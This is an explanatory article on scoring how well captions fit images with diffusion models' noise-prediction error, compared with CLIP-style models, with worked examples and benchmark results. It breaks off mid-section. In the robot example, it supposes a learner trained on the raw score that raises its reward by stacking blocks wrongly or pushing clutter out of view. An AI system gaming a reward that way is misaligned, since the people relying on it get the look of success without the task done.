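# Can a diffusion model's matching score tell a correct arrangement from the right objects arranged wrongly?

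## What the score measures and which mistake it must catch

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion or Google's Imagen, is a neural network that starts with pure noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture from a written description. The same network can also score how well a caption fits an existing picture. Researchers add noise to the picture, give the network the caption, and measure how accurately it predicts the noise. A more accurate prediction indicates a better fit. Since 2023, a small number of papers have tested how far this score can replace the usual tools for matching images with text, especially for captions whose meaning depends on how the parts of a scene relate to each other.

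Suppose a robot learns by trial and error, and its reward for each attempt is the score of the final camera picture against the caption "a red block on top of a blue block". In the correct scene, the red block sits on the blue one. In the swapped scene, the blue block sits on the red one. In the missing-block scene, there is only a red block. The correct scene has to score higher than both of the others. The missing-block scene is easier to mark down because it has nothing blue in it. The swapped scene contains every item in the caption, so a score that only checks for "red", "blue" and "block" gives it the full reward, and a robot trained on that score can keep stacking the blocks in the wrong order without losing any reward.

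*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026), a benchmark of image pairs that differ by one small edit, makes the same distinction. A "modify" edit changes one thing, such as the colour of a metal tin or the presence of an object. A "swap" edit exchanges a property or a role between two things, so both images contain the same elements and checking what is present can't distinguish them. A hard negative is a wrong caption or image that differs from the right one in a single respect, and swapped scenes are the hard negatives that matter most here.

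### Predicting noise with a caption

The training procedure in common use comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. One round of it goes like this:

1. Take a picture x from the training set.
2. Draw a timestep t at random between 1 and 1,000. The timestep sets the level of noise, from almost none to almost pure noise.
3. Draw the noise ε, one random number from a bell curve for every value in the picture.
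4. Mix the two: xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε. The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the lowest timestep to nearly 0 at the highest. Where aₜ is 0.25, the picture enters at half strength and the noise at 0.87.
5. Give the network xₜ and t, let it predict ε, and adjust its weights to shrink the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction.

That squared difference is the noise-prediction error. A text-to-image model is trained the same way but also receives each picture's caption. Stable Diffusion does this with a compressed version of the image instead of the raw pixels. Its third generation trains on a somewhat different objective (flow matching), but Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) rewrite that objective as noise prediction in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, so the same score can be computed for those models too.

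A fitting caption should lower the error because it changes how probable each possible clean picture is. The network already has the mixture xₜ, so guessing the noise amounts to guessing the clean picture. Under heavy noise, many clean pictures are compatible with what remains visible, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given the caption.

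Suppose the noise on the correct scene leaves the outlines of two stacked blocks but hides their colours. Without a caption, the best guess for the upper block is an average of all the colours that blocks come in. With the goal caption, the guess becomes red above and blue below, and the error falls. For the swapped scene, the same caption leads to a guess with red where the picture has blue. For the missing-block scene, the guess includes a blue block that isn't there. This assumes the network connects "red" with the upper block. If the caption only makes red and blue more probable somewhere in the picture, the error falls equally for the correct and swapped scenes, and the score cannot distinguish them.

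In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Clark and Jaini (2023) show how the prompt changes denoising. They have Imagen denoise the same noised image under two different prompts and print the results beside the original. Because the noise is identical, any difference between the two outputs comes from the text.

*Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also gives a mathematical reason to trust the quantity. It shows that for an ideal denoiser, half the drop in error that a caption brings, summed over all noise levels, equals the logarithm of how many times more likely the caption makes the picture. A misleading caption makes the picture less likely and raises the error, so the drop can be negative. Trained networks only approximate the ideal denoiser, and Kong and colleagues caution that an estimate from a real network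 may therefore be too high or too low.

The matching score of an image under a caption is the negative of the model's average noise-prediction error, so a higher score means a better fit. The relative score is how much the caption reduces that error compared with no caption. A diffusion classifier is a diffusion model that picks the caption with the lowest error from several options.

### One vector for the image, one for the caption

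The established alternative is a contrastive model. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced the standard example, OpenAI's CLIP. One of CLIP's two networks turns the image into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and the other turns the caption into a vector of the same length. The pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is high when they point in nearly the same direction.

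Training used 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. Within each batch, it raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the roughly one billion false pairings. Radford and colleagues first tried predicting the exact words of each caption, but the model learned too slowly, so they switched to the easier task of predicting only which text as a whole belongs with which image.

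A model can do well on the easier task by treating a caption as a "bag of words", an unordered collection. A photograph of the correct block scene shares its batch with captions about beaches, cats and wedding cakes, and any caption containing "red", "blue" and "block" will score higher than those, whatever the word order. The batch hardly ever includes "a blue block on top of a red block", the one caption that would expose the shortcut, so training of this kind does little to teach the model word order. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. When they shuffled the words in the captions of two standard retrieval datasets, most models still found the right matches nearly as often.

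*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) puts an upper limit on the penalty a scorer incurs for ignoring which object has which property. The theorem concerns a simplified training loss with one wrong caption per picture. Let π be the share of wrong captions that are exact swaps, and π′ the share that contain the same words by coincidence. The penalty is at most (π + π′) × log 2, plus a term that becomes tiny when the other wrong captions are easy to reject. If one wrong caption in a million were a swap and coincidences never happened, the main term would be about 0.0000007, too small to stand out from ordinary training noise.

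Using a single vector per caption also makes the shortcut easy to implement. The crudest method gives every word its own vector and adds them up. "A red block on top of a blue block" and "a blue block on top of a red block" contain the same nine words, so their sums are identical and any picture gets the same score with either caption. CLIP's text network processes words in order, so it doesn't have to give both captions the same vector. Researchers disagree about whether some milder version of this problem is unavoidable.

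*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that no set of vectors under cosine similarity can represent the basic content of images and also represent attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. The proof places the vector of a two-object image as close as possible to the vectors of its two objects and as far as possible from all the others, which makes it the sum of the two. Lo sets weaker conditions that some vectors can meet. The right caption must outscore every wrong one by some margin, and objects in the picture must outscore absent ones. A matching task needs correct rankings, not optimal positions, so Lo's conditions seem fairer. If so, the failure of today's models has more to do with what their training rewards than with geometry.

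OpenAI's DALL-E 2, described in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), generates images from a CLIP vector. Given "a red cube on top of a blue cube", almost exactly the block example, it had more trouble putting the colours on the right cubes than GLIDE, a diffusion model that doesn't rely on such a vector. One possible reason, proposed in the paper, is that the CLIP vector does not explicitly bind attributes to objects.

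Later work complicates that guess. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained linear classifiers to read the colour of one particular object off a CLIP vector for a two-object scene. The classifiers were right almost every time, on both image and text vectors. But when the researchers compared an image vector with the vectors of the right caption and the swapped one, the choice between the captions was close to chance. So each vector holds the information about which object has which colour, but the comparison loses it. A linear transformation of the text vectors, trained on swapped captions, recovered part of it. That fits well with Lo's account, in which training did almost nothing to make the image and text vectors agree about assignments.

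A diffusion model's denoising network takes in the caption word by word at many internal points, rather than making a single comparison as CLIP does. Training corrects the network's prediction at every position in the image, and Jeong and colleagues suggest that this detailed feedback may make it harder for the model to rely on shortcuts. However, Clark and Jaini note that the Stable Diffusion version they tested still uses CLIP's text network to encode the caption, so the denoiser cannot use any distinction that this network drops.

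### From drawing to recognising

The field is based on the hypothesis that a model able to draw an arrangement should also recognise it. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Geoffrey Hinton, who argued in "To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images" that learning to produce images is a good route to classifying them.

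Suppose a diffusion model draws red-on-blue nearly every time under the goal caption, and blue-on-red nearly every time under the reversed caption. It then gives a typical drawing of the correct scene a higher probability under the goal caption than under the reversed one. The matching score estimates the logarithm of that probability, so it should pick the right caption.

One of several reasons to doubt the score is that diffusion models get arrangements wrong when they generate images. *ORCA* (2026), which proposes a better way to train these models, starts from the observation that in scenes with several objects, current generators still attach attributes to the wrong objects, reverse spatial relations and miscount. If a model cannot reliably draw a red object on a blue one, we have no reason to expect it to recognise that arrangement.

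The argument also may not carry over from generated images to photographs. It covers pictures like those the network would produce, but a robot's camera may deliver something quite different, with poor light and a cluttered table. Image generators also usually exaggerate the difference between the predictions with and without the caption, a technique called classifier-free guidance. The plain noise-prediction error doesn't include this exaggeration, so a caption that is strong enough to shape a generated image may still have only a faint effect on the score.

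Critics can also cite the *Generative AI Paradox*, a study discussed by Jeong and colleagues, which concluded that a model able to generate something may still fail to understand it. For images, however, that study used one model to generate and a different one, such as CLIP, to discriminate. A diffusion classifier uses the same network for both, so it tests the hypothesis much more directly.

### Four abilities

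Tests of the score focus on four abilities. In the examples below, the colour pair comes from Koishigarina and colleagues, the parking meter from Jeong and colleagues, and the horse from Yuksekgonul and colleagues. The counting pair is made up.

| Ability | Caption that fits the picture | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | an orange square and a blue triangle | a blue square and an orange triangle |
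| Spatial relations | a parking meter left of a teddy bear | the same caption with "right" in place of "left" |
| Counting | two blocks on a table | three blocks on a table |
| Word order | the horse is eating the grass | the grass is eating the horse |

Attribute binding means assigning each property to the object that has it. It can fail even when the captions being compared use different words. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a strawberry and a banana, for which a model may prefer "a yellow strawberry" to "a red strawberry". A bag of concepts records only that the picture contains yellow and a strawberry, not which object is yellow.

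For spatial relations, the hard negative may change the relation word, as with the parking meter, or keep it and swap the objects, as in "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". In both cases, knowing which objects are in the picture isn't enough to pick the right caption. For counting, the model has to match the number in the caption to separate objects that look much alike, such as blocks. For word order, the hard negative uses the same words in a different order to describe a different event, usually by reversing who does what to whom.

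Checking the block goal requires both attribute binding and spatial relations. The two blocks differ only in colour, so swapping their colours produces the same scene as swapping their positions. A score will miss the mistake if it doesn't capture both which block is red and what "on top of" means.

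## Computing the score for competing captions

To test whether the matching score can distinguish the correct arrangement from the swapped one, a program scores one picture under two captions, "a red block on top of a blue block" and "a blue block on top of a red block", and picks the caption with the higher score. Jeong et al. and Fathi et al. both follow the procedure that Li et al. set out in 2023. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) still describes the method in much the same way.

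### One picture, several captions

With Stable Diffusion 2.0, the steps are:

1. Resize the picture until its shorter side measures 512 pixels, cut a 512 × 512 square from the centre, and encode it. The encoder compresses 786,432 pixel values into a latent z, a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position, or 16,384 numbers in all.
2. Draw N pairs of a timestep and a noise sample, (tⱼ, εⱼ), and keep this list fixed.
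3. For each pair, mix the latent with the noise: zⱼ = √aⱼ · z + √(1 − aⱼ) · εⱼ.
4. Give the network zⱼ, tⱼ and the goal caption, and store the noise it predicts. Then give it the same zⱼ and tⱼ with the reversed caption.
5. Subtract each prediction from the true noise, square the differences and add them up over all 16,384 numbers.
6. Average the results for each caption and choose the caption with the lowest average.

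The centre crop in step 1 cuts off the left and right edges of a wide camera picture. Any block there is lost before scoring starts, so every caption is scored against an image without it.

Steps 3 to 6 amount to one formula:

E(c) = (1/N) · Σⱼ wⱼ · ‖εⱼ − ε̂(zⱼ, tⱼ, c)‖²

Here c is the caption, ε̂ is the network's prediction, and the double bars with the small 2 stand for the sum of squares from step 5. The timestep weight is wⱼ. Li and colleagues set it to 1 everywhere, though some later work learns it from labelled examples. The matching score is −E(c).

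This formula is justified because −E(c) approximates the logarithm of p(x | c), the probability the model gives to picture x under caption c. Computing that probability exactly would require adding up every path the model could take from pure noise to the picture, which is not feasible. Diffusion models are instead trained on the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the logarithm. The ELBO is a constant minus a weighted sum of the noise-prediction errors, plus a small term for the last denoising step. Li and colleagues drop the small term and replace the weights with 1, which leaves a constant minus E(c). The constant is the same for every caption, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen.

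A lower bound can still rank two captions wrongly. Suppose the true logarithms are −100 for the goal caption and −102 for the reversed one, but the bounds are −108 and −105. The goal caption is more probable, but its bound is lower, so the reversed caption is chosen. Equal weights also move the formula further from the bound, though this seems to improve accuracy. Li and colleagues compared the two weightings on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, using a diffusion model trained on class labels. Equal weights classified 77.5% of the images correctly, and the bound's own weights 71.6%. The link to likelihood therefore explains why the score might work, but doesn't guarantee a correct ranking for any particular pair of captions.

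Bayes' rule turns the errors into probabilities for the captions. It multiplies p(x | c) by the caption's prior, meaning its probability before anyone looks at the picture, and divides by the total over all captions. With equal priors, these cancel:

P(cᵢ | x) ≈ exp(−E(cᵢ)) / Σₖ exp(−E(cₖ))

Equal priors suit a test of arrangement because the test is supposed to measure what the model gets from the picture. A prior taken from ordinary language would favour "the horse is eating the grass" over "the grass is eating the horse" whatever the picture showed.

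### Why the captions must share their noise

The table gives invented errors for four draws on a picture of the correct block scene. The last column shows the result if the program keeps the timesteps but draws new noise for the reversed caption.

| Draw | Timestep | Goal caption | Reversed caption, same noise | Reversed caption, new noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 418.2 | 418.5 | 411.9 |
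| 2 | 400 | 247.6 | 248.7 | 250.3 |
| 3 | 600 | 151.9 | 153.2 | 149.0 |
| 4 | 800 | 83.1 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Average | | 225.2 | 226.05 | 223.9 |

When both captions are scored with the same noise, the goal caption has the lower error in every row, by 0.85 on average. When the reversed caption is scored with new noise, its error is lower by 1.3, because the new samples were by chance easier to predict. Changing the caption changes the error by about 1, while a new noise sample changes it by about 4 and a new timestep by hundreds. Using the same noise samples and timesteps for both captions cancels the two larger effects.

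With shared noise, the four differences are 0.3, 1.1, 1.3 and 0.7, so their average of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.22. With separate noise, each difference also picks up a random shift of about 4, and reaching the same precision would take roughly 325 draws per caption, about 80 times as many. Clark and Jaini found that shared noise cut the number of samples they needed with Imagen on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by a factor of about 100.

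Li and colleagues plotted the effect of sharing noise for a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog under two prompts, one naming that breed and the other naming the Samoyed, a similar white dog. They used four noise samples and evaluated each at all 1,000 timesteps. The error for a single prompt varied greatly between noise samples, but the difference between the two prompts' errors was much steadier. They write that without shared noise, even thousands of samples don't reliably separate the classes. They compare sharing noise to a paired statistical test, in which each patient receives both treatments and the analysis uses only the difference within each patient.

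P(cᵢ | x) is not a confidence level, because its value depends on whether the program adds up or averages the 16,384 numbers in step 5. In the invented example, adding them up gives a gap of 0.85 and a probability of 70% for the goal caption. Averaging them would shrink the gap to about 0.00005 and the probability to 50.001%, though the goal caption would still win.

With a fixed list of draws, a second run on the same picture gives the same answer, but that answer can still be wrong. A different list can change which caption wins. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Noise Matters*, call this dependence on the draws noise instability and consider it a basic weakness of diffusion classifiers.

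### Settings that change the result

The usual way to reduce instability is to take more draws. Li and colleagues used 1,000 evenly spaced timesteps for each image–caption pair in their test of word order, while Fathi and colleagues used 50 and Jeong and colleagues used 30. Accuracy improved more slowly with added draws when Li and colleagues concentrated them on a few timesteps around the middle instead of spacing them evenly.

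Jeong and colleagues checked what 30 draws cost them by repeating part of their study with 100. They used Self-Bench, their own test set of images generated by three versions of Stable Diffusion. The medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3 gained most:

| Images and task | 30 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Its own images, position (113 images) | 82.3% | 93.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 images, two objects (129 images) | 56.6% | 78.3% |
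| Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, position (6 images) | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The largest jump is in the last row, but it is two more correct answers out of six. The other two rows each cover more than a hundred images, so a result for this model at 30 draws probably understates what it can do. The older versions gained less on most tasks, and a few of their position results fell slightly.

Resolution had a similar effect. On its own images, Stable Diffusion 3 got 96.3% of the counting questions right at the original size and 58.3% after resizing. Its position score fell from 93.8% to 70.8%. Resizing did not always lower scores, although Jeong and colleagues conclude that larger images are always better. On Stable Diffusion 2.0's images, it raised the position score from 44.7% to 52.6% and the score for assigning colours to objects from 59.7% to 69.4%. Those two sets contain only 19 and 36 images,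 so these exceptions may be due to chance.

Higher resolution doesn't help in every model. Imagen generates a 64 × 64 picture and then enlarges it with two further diffusion models. Clark and Jaini found that the enlarging models classified poorly, because they receive the small picture as well as the caption, and the picture already contains nearly all the information the caption could add. Only the 64 × 64 model was useful for scoring, and at that size a toy block on a cluttered table may cover just a few pixels.

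Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the caption's effect on the prediction, which could widen the gap between captions, but Li and colleagues got their best accuracy on photographs of pets without it. The guided prediction is (1 + w) · ε̂(c) − w · ε̂(no caption), where w sets the strength, and w = 0 (no guidance) beat the other strengths they tried. Jeong and colleagues largely agree. Li and colleagues suspect that the classifier fails on uncertain pictures, where guidance shifts the errors unpredictably. A simpler reason to leave guidance out is that the network learned to make its unguided prediction as accurate as possible, so exaggerating it moves it away from the best guess for the right caption as well as the wrong one.

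Numerical precision matters because the gaps between the captions' errors are so small. Most programs run the network with 16-bit numbers to save time, which hardly affects accuracy, but the errors need more digits. Between 2,048 and 4,096, 16-bit numbers are spaced 2 apart, so errors of 3,000.2 and 3,000.9 both become 3,000 and the captions tie. Jeong and colleagues therefore convert the errors to 32-bit numbers. When captions tie for the lowest error, the usual routine for finding the minimum returns the first one in the list, so if a benchmark always lists the right caption first, every tie counts as a correct answer.

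Squaring the differences is also a choice. Li and colleagues found that absolute differences did better on roughly half of their datasets, and they couldn't explain why. Switching to absolute differences raised accuracy from 84.4% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but lowered it from 43.4% to 36.8% on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles. They used whichever version worked better for each dataset, so the reported accuracy is somewhat inflated. Someone scoring a new kind of scene without labelled examples can't make that choice, but squared differences at least match how the network was trained.

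### Turning Stable Diffusion 3 into a noise predictor

Stable Diffusion 3 doesn't predict noise directly. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, describe its training, which connects picture and noise by a straight line. The timestep t runs from 0 to 1, and the mixture is

zₜ = (1 − t) · z + t · ε

The network predicts the velocity v = ε − z, the direction from the picture to the noise. Since the program knows zₜ and t, it can work out the noise that any predicted velocity v̂ implies:

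ε̂ = zₜ + (1 − t) · v̂

For a single number in the latent with z = 2, ε = −1 and t = 0.75, the mixture is −0.25 and the true velocity is −3. If the network predicts a velocity of −2.6, the implied noise is −0.25 + 0.25 × (−2.6) = −0.9. The squared error is 0.16 for the velocity and 0.01 for the noise.

The ratio between the two errors is (1 − t)², here 1/16. The conversion therefore preserves the order of the captions at any single timestep but changes each timestep's weight in the average. At t = 0.9, an error in velocity counts for a hundredth as much after conversion to an error in noise. Close to t = 1, the formula returns the mixture almost unchanged whatever the network predicts, so the caption has hardly any influence. Esser and colleagues give t/(1 − t) as the weight that restores the original training objective, but their general formula also multiplies this by 1/(t(1 − t)), so the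 total weight is 1/(1 − t)².

Jeong and colleagues gave all noise errors equal weight. They also tried weights that imitate the training of Stable Diffusion 3, which draws timesteps near the middle of the range more often than those at the ends. With these weights, accuracy on images from the other Stable Diffusion versions never exceeded 11% on any task. Guessing would give 25% on the position questions, which offer four captions each. A result that far below chance suggests a systematic error rather than just a noisier score, so it makes sense to check any conversion on a few easy pictures first.

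Straight-line training does not seem to harm classification by itself. Wang and Chen compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version retrained this way, using one noise sample per image. The retrained version scored 70.2% on CIFAR-10, against 47.3% for the original, and 56.2% on photographs of pets, against 39.9%.

### How long it takes

Jeong and colleagues scored 230 images with four captions each on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. This took about 15 minutes with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 30 minutes with Stable Diffusion 3, or roughly one and two seconds per image-caption pair. Each pair used 30 draws, for a total of 27,600 noise predictions per model. Using 100 draws would more than triple the running time.

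This computing time is manageable for a benchmark, but it adds up for the robot. Scoring 100,000 final pictures under both the goal caption and the reversed one would take the processor a little over two days with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about four and a half days with Stable Diffusion 3. A diffusion classifier has to run its network again for every caption, whereas CLIP encodes each picture only once, however many captions there are.

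A program can save time by dropping unlikely captions early, though this saves little when there are only two. For pictures of pets, Li and colleagues tried every breed 25 times, then tried the five with the lowest errors another 225 times, which took 18 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card. Clark and Jaini drop a class once a paired t-test shows that it is very unlikely to score best, which made their method a further eight to ten times more efficient. Li and colleagues still needed about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet picture, because there are 1,000 possible classes.

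### Attention maps and learned noise

Some researchers have changed the score itself. He, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Discffusion*, ignore the predicted noise and use the network's attention maps instead. An attention map records how strongly each position in the picture draws on each word of the caption. If Aᵢⱼ is the value for position i and word j, and there are n positions, the score is

f = (1/n) · Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(Aᵢⱼ)

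The inner part combines the values for all words at one position in a way that favours the largest, and the outer part averages over positions. The method then averages this over layers and timesteps. In He and colleagues' method, the attention layers can also be tuned on a few labelled examples.

This formula probably doesn't suit the block problem, because it discards where the attention falls. For example, if the upper block's position attends to "red" with weight 0.8 and "blue" with weight 0.2, and the lower block's position has the reverse weights, swapping the two rows of weights doesn't change the score. A swap can change the score only if the wrong arrangement also changes how strongly the positions attend to the words.

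Discffusion's results are mixed. On *Winoground*, a benchmark that pairs two photographs with two captions made of the same words, He and colleagues measured how often each method chose the right caption for both photographs. Without tuning, Discffusion scored 34.1%, the ordinary diffusion classifier 37.8% and CLIP 30.7%. Discffusion was slightly better than the diffusion classifier at choosing the right photograph for each caption. Jeong and colleagues later compared the methods on images that each model had generated itself. Discffusion did much worse with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about equally well with the two newer versions, so they used noise-prediction errors for the rest of their study. Repeated draws also slow Discffusion down. On a dataset of descriptions of objects in photographs, going from 10 to 100 timesteps raised its accuracy from 75.9% to 78.3% and its running time from 0.85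 to 8.3 hours.

Wang and Chen keep the noise-prediction error but replace the random noise with optimised noise. They reason that captions can be told apart only if the noise destroys something in the image that the captions describe differently. Random noise often damages the background, while better-chosen noise would damage the parts that identify the object.

The NoOp method of Wang and Chen fixes the timestep at 500 and leaves the diffusion model unchanged. From a few labelled images per class, it learns one noise pattern for the whole dataset and a small network that adjusts the pattern to each picture. The raw errors for different classes were so close together that training barely progressed, so Wang and Chen rescaled the errors by their average and spread. As predicted, the learned noise became coarser on CIFAR-10, where overall shape distinguishes the classes, and finer on a dataset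 of textures.

On ImageNet, one random noise sample gave 17.3% accuracy and an average over five gave 25.9%. NoOp, trained on 16 labelled images per class, reached 29.1% and took about a quarter of the five-sample method's computing time, including training. But five samples at one timestep is a weak baseline. On the pet photographs, NoOp reached 47.2% with Stable Diffusion 2.0, while Li and colleagues got 87.3% from the same model by spreading up to 250 draws over the whole range of timesteps. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that learned noise improves a score that takes little computation but doesn't replace the full procedure.

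Earlier attempts to choose the noise by hand had failed. On a subset of the pet photographs, Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 87.5% to 41.3% when they set the noise to zero, and to 49.9% when they cut off all values beyond ±1, probably because the network had not been trained on such inputs. NoOp's patterns stay much closer to ordinary noise. In one comparison, the learned noise had a variance of 1.03, compared with 1.00 for the random sample.

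Wang and Chen tested NoOp on recognising objects and textures, not on arrangements. Noise trained to help recognise a block would not necessarily help show which block is on top, so applying NoOp to the blocks would probably require labelled pictures of correct and swapped scenes. The score's accuracy would then depend partly on those labels, and it would no longer show what the diffusion model had learned about arrangements on its own.

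## Comparing several images under one caption

The procedure described so far chooses between captions for one picture. To reward a robot, the learning algorithm must instead find which of many final pictures best fits a fixed goal caption. A score that chooses captions well can still fail at choosing pictures, because some pictures are harder to denoise than others. That difference cancels out when comparing captions for the same picture, but it still affects comparisons between pictures.

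Most of the published evidence is about choosing between captions for a single image. Jeong and colleagues tested diffusion classifiers on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks and mainly measured how often the model chose the right caption. Li and colleagues reported only caption choice on Winoground, although every Winoground item has two images that could also be compared under one caption.

### Winoground's three scores

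The benchmark comes from Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*. Four experts put together 400 items by hand. Each item has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Each caption fits one of the photographs. The model under test scores all four combinations of image and caption, and each item then counts as a pass or a fail on three measures:

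| Measure | What has to hold | Pass rate for random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Text score | On each image, the right caption beats the wrong one | 25% |
| Image score | Under each caption, the right image beats the wrong one | 25% |
| Group score | Both of the above | 16.7% |

The chance level for the group score is one in six because the two correct combinations must have the two highest of the four scores, and there are six possible top pairs. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) uses the names "text score" and "image score" the other way round, so comparing results across papers requires checking the definitions.

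Crowd workers, who saw one image and one caption at a time, reached 89.5% on the text score, 88.5% on the image score and 85.5% on the group score. A small version of CLIP got 30.75%, 10.5% and 8%. Every model that Thrush and colleagues tested did worse at choosing images than at choosing captions, and newer contrastive models show the same gap. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports a text score of 38.75% and an image score of 17% for SigLIP 2-Giant, a large recent model from Google.

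Both of these image scores are below the 25% expected by chance, so random guessing alone can't explain them. A model falls below chance if it tends to favour the same image under both captions, because it must then get one of the two choices wrong. Most models had a group score of zero on items whose two photographs come from the same series, and Thrush and colleagues took this as a sign of a similar bias, with the models always choosing one image, or one caption, whatever it was paired with.

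### The easiest picture wins

In *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?*, Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2023) gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 one caption and ten similar photographs, and chose the photograph with the lowest noise-prediction error. This found the right one 11.1% of the time, against 10% for guessing. They concluded that the error depends almost entirely on the image. For example, a bare wall is easier to denoise than a pile of gravel, whatever the caption.

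In this invented example, image A shows the correct block scene on a cluttered workbench, and image B shows the swapped scene on a bare table. Caption 1 is the goal caption, and caption 2 is the reversed one. Each error is an average over the numbers in the latent, so it is much smaller than the sums used earlier.

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 | No caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, error | 0.100 | 0.104 | 0.106 |
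| Image B, error | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.084 |
| Image A, relative score | 0.006 | 0.002 | |
| Image B, relative score | 0.001 | 0.004 | |

A diffusion classifier chooses the right caption for each image, because caption 1 has the lower error on image A and caption 2 has the lower error on image B. This item passes the text score. But under caption 1, the goal caption, the error is 0.083 for image B and 0.100 for image A, so choosing the image with the lower raw error selects the swapped scene. Image B also has the lower error under caption 2, so the same image is chosen for both captions and the item fails the image score.

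A robot rewarded with the raw matching score would get a higher reward for the wrong arrangement on a tidy table than for the right one on a messy table. It could also raise its reward without touching the blocks, for instance by pushing clutter out of the camera's view.

### Subtracting the error without a caption

The remedy of Krojer and colleagues, which they call DiffusionITM, is to run the network once more without a caption and measure how much the caption helps:

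R(x, c) = E(x, no caption) − E(x, c)

This is the relative score. In the example, caption 1 lowers the error by 0.006 on image A and by only 0.001 on image B, so it is now matched to image A. Caption 2 lowers the error by 0.004 on image B and by 0.002 on image A, so it is matched to image B. The subtraction only affects which image is chosen for a caption. It can't change which caption is chosen for an image, because the same no-caption error enters both of that image's scores.

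The likelihood reading of the score explains why this is a better quantity for a reward. The relative score estimates how much more probable the caption makes the picture, and Bayes' rule turns this around:

R(x, c) ≈ log p(x | c) − log p(x) = log p(c | x) − log p(c)

With one fixed caption, log p(c) is the same for every picture, so the relative score ranks pictures by how probable the caption is given the picture, which is close to testing whether the caption is true. The raw score ranks them by how probable the picture is given the caption, which favours plain, ordinary pictures. However, both likelihoods in the relative score are only lower bounds, and *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) points out that the difference between two bounds is neither a bound nor a guaranteed approximation.

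Krojer and colleagues tested the subtraction on four image-choice benchmarks, with 250 noise samples per image–caption pair. Flickr30K contains everyday photographs, mostly of people. SVO pairs photographs that differ only in the subject, the verb or the object. In ImageCoDe, the model must pick one of ten very similar pictures using a description that a person wrote for a guessing game. The last column gives results for OpenCLIP, an openly available CLIP-type contrastive model.

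| Task | Guessing | Raw error | Relative score | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K, ten lookalikes | 10% | 11.1% | 61.5% | 79.9% |
| SVO, subject differs | 50% | 55.0% | 80.5% | 90.7% |
| SVO, verb differs | 50% | 50.6% | 77.3% | 85.6% |
| SVO, object differs | 50% | 48.7% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| ImageCoDe, photographs | 10% | 8.9% | 42.5% | 69.8% |
| ImageCoDe, video frames | 10% | 9.0% | 21.1% | 26.0% |
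| Winoground, image score | 25% | 0.25% | 10.2% | 11.25% |

One extra subtraction raises the score's accuracy from chance to a useful level on most of these tasks, so the model's predictions already reflected the captions. The score is still less accurate than OpenCLIP in every row, including Flickr30K, where the comparison somewhat favours the diffusion model because the ten lookalikes are the photographs that another CLIP model rated most similar.

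The Winoground row looks different because an item passes only if both captions are matched to the right image. With the raw error, one image nearly always scored better under both captions, and only one of the 400 items passed. With the relative score, 10.2% passed, which is still well below chance, so the subtraction can't have removed the whole offset between images.

One likely reason is that the two captions share most of their content. We can add an image C to the example, a close-up of the swapped scene with errors of 0.071 under caption 1, 0.070 under caption 2 and 0.080 without a caption. Both captions lower the error a lot because both correctly mention a red block and a blue block, and the blocks fill the frame. Image C's relative score under caption 1 is 0.009, higher than the correct scene's 0.006, even though caption 2 fits image C slightly better. Subtracting the no-caption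 error removes the effect of the picture's general difficulty, but not the help that any caption about these objects would give.

The subtraction also works less well with some diffusion models. When Krojer and colleagues tried the newer Stable Diffusion XL, it scored below version 2.1 on all but three subtasks, and two images tied for first place far more often. They looked for a bug and found none. Rounding might account for some of the ties, but they didn't explain the lower scores.

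### What happens when the score is a reward

Lee and colleagues wanted an image generator to improve by scoring its own pictures, so they tested the offset with a learning algorithm that compares many images made from one prompt. Their generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, made 16 images for each prompt. An object detector checked one set of prompts' images for the requested objects and properties, and text-recognition software checked another set's for the requested lettering. They then took pairs of images made from the same prompt and counted how often a score ranked the more correct one higher.

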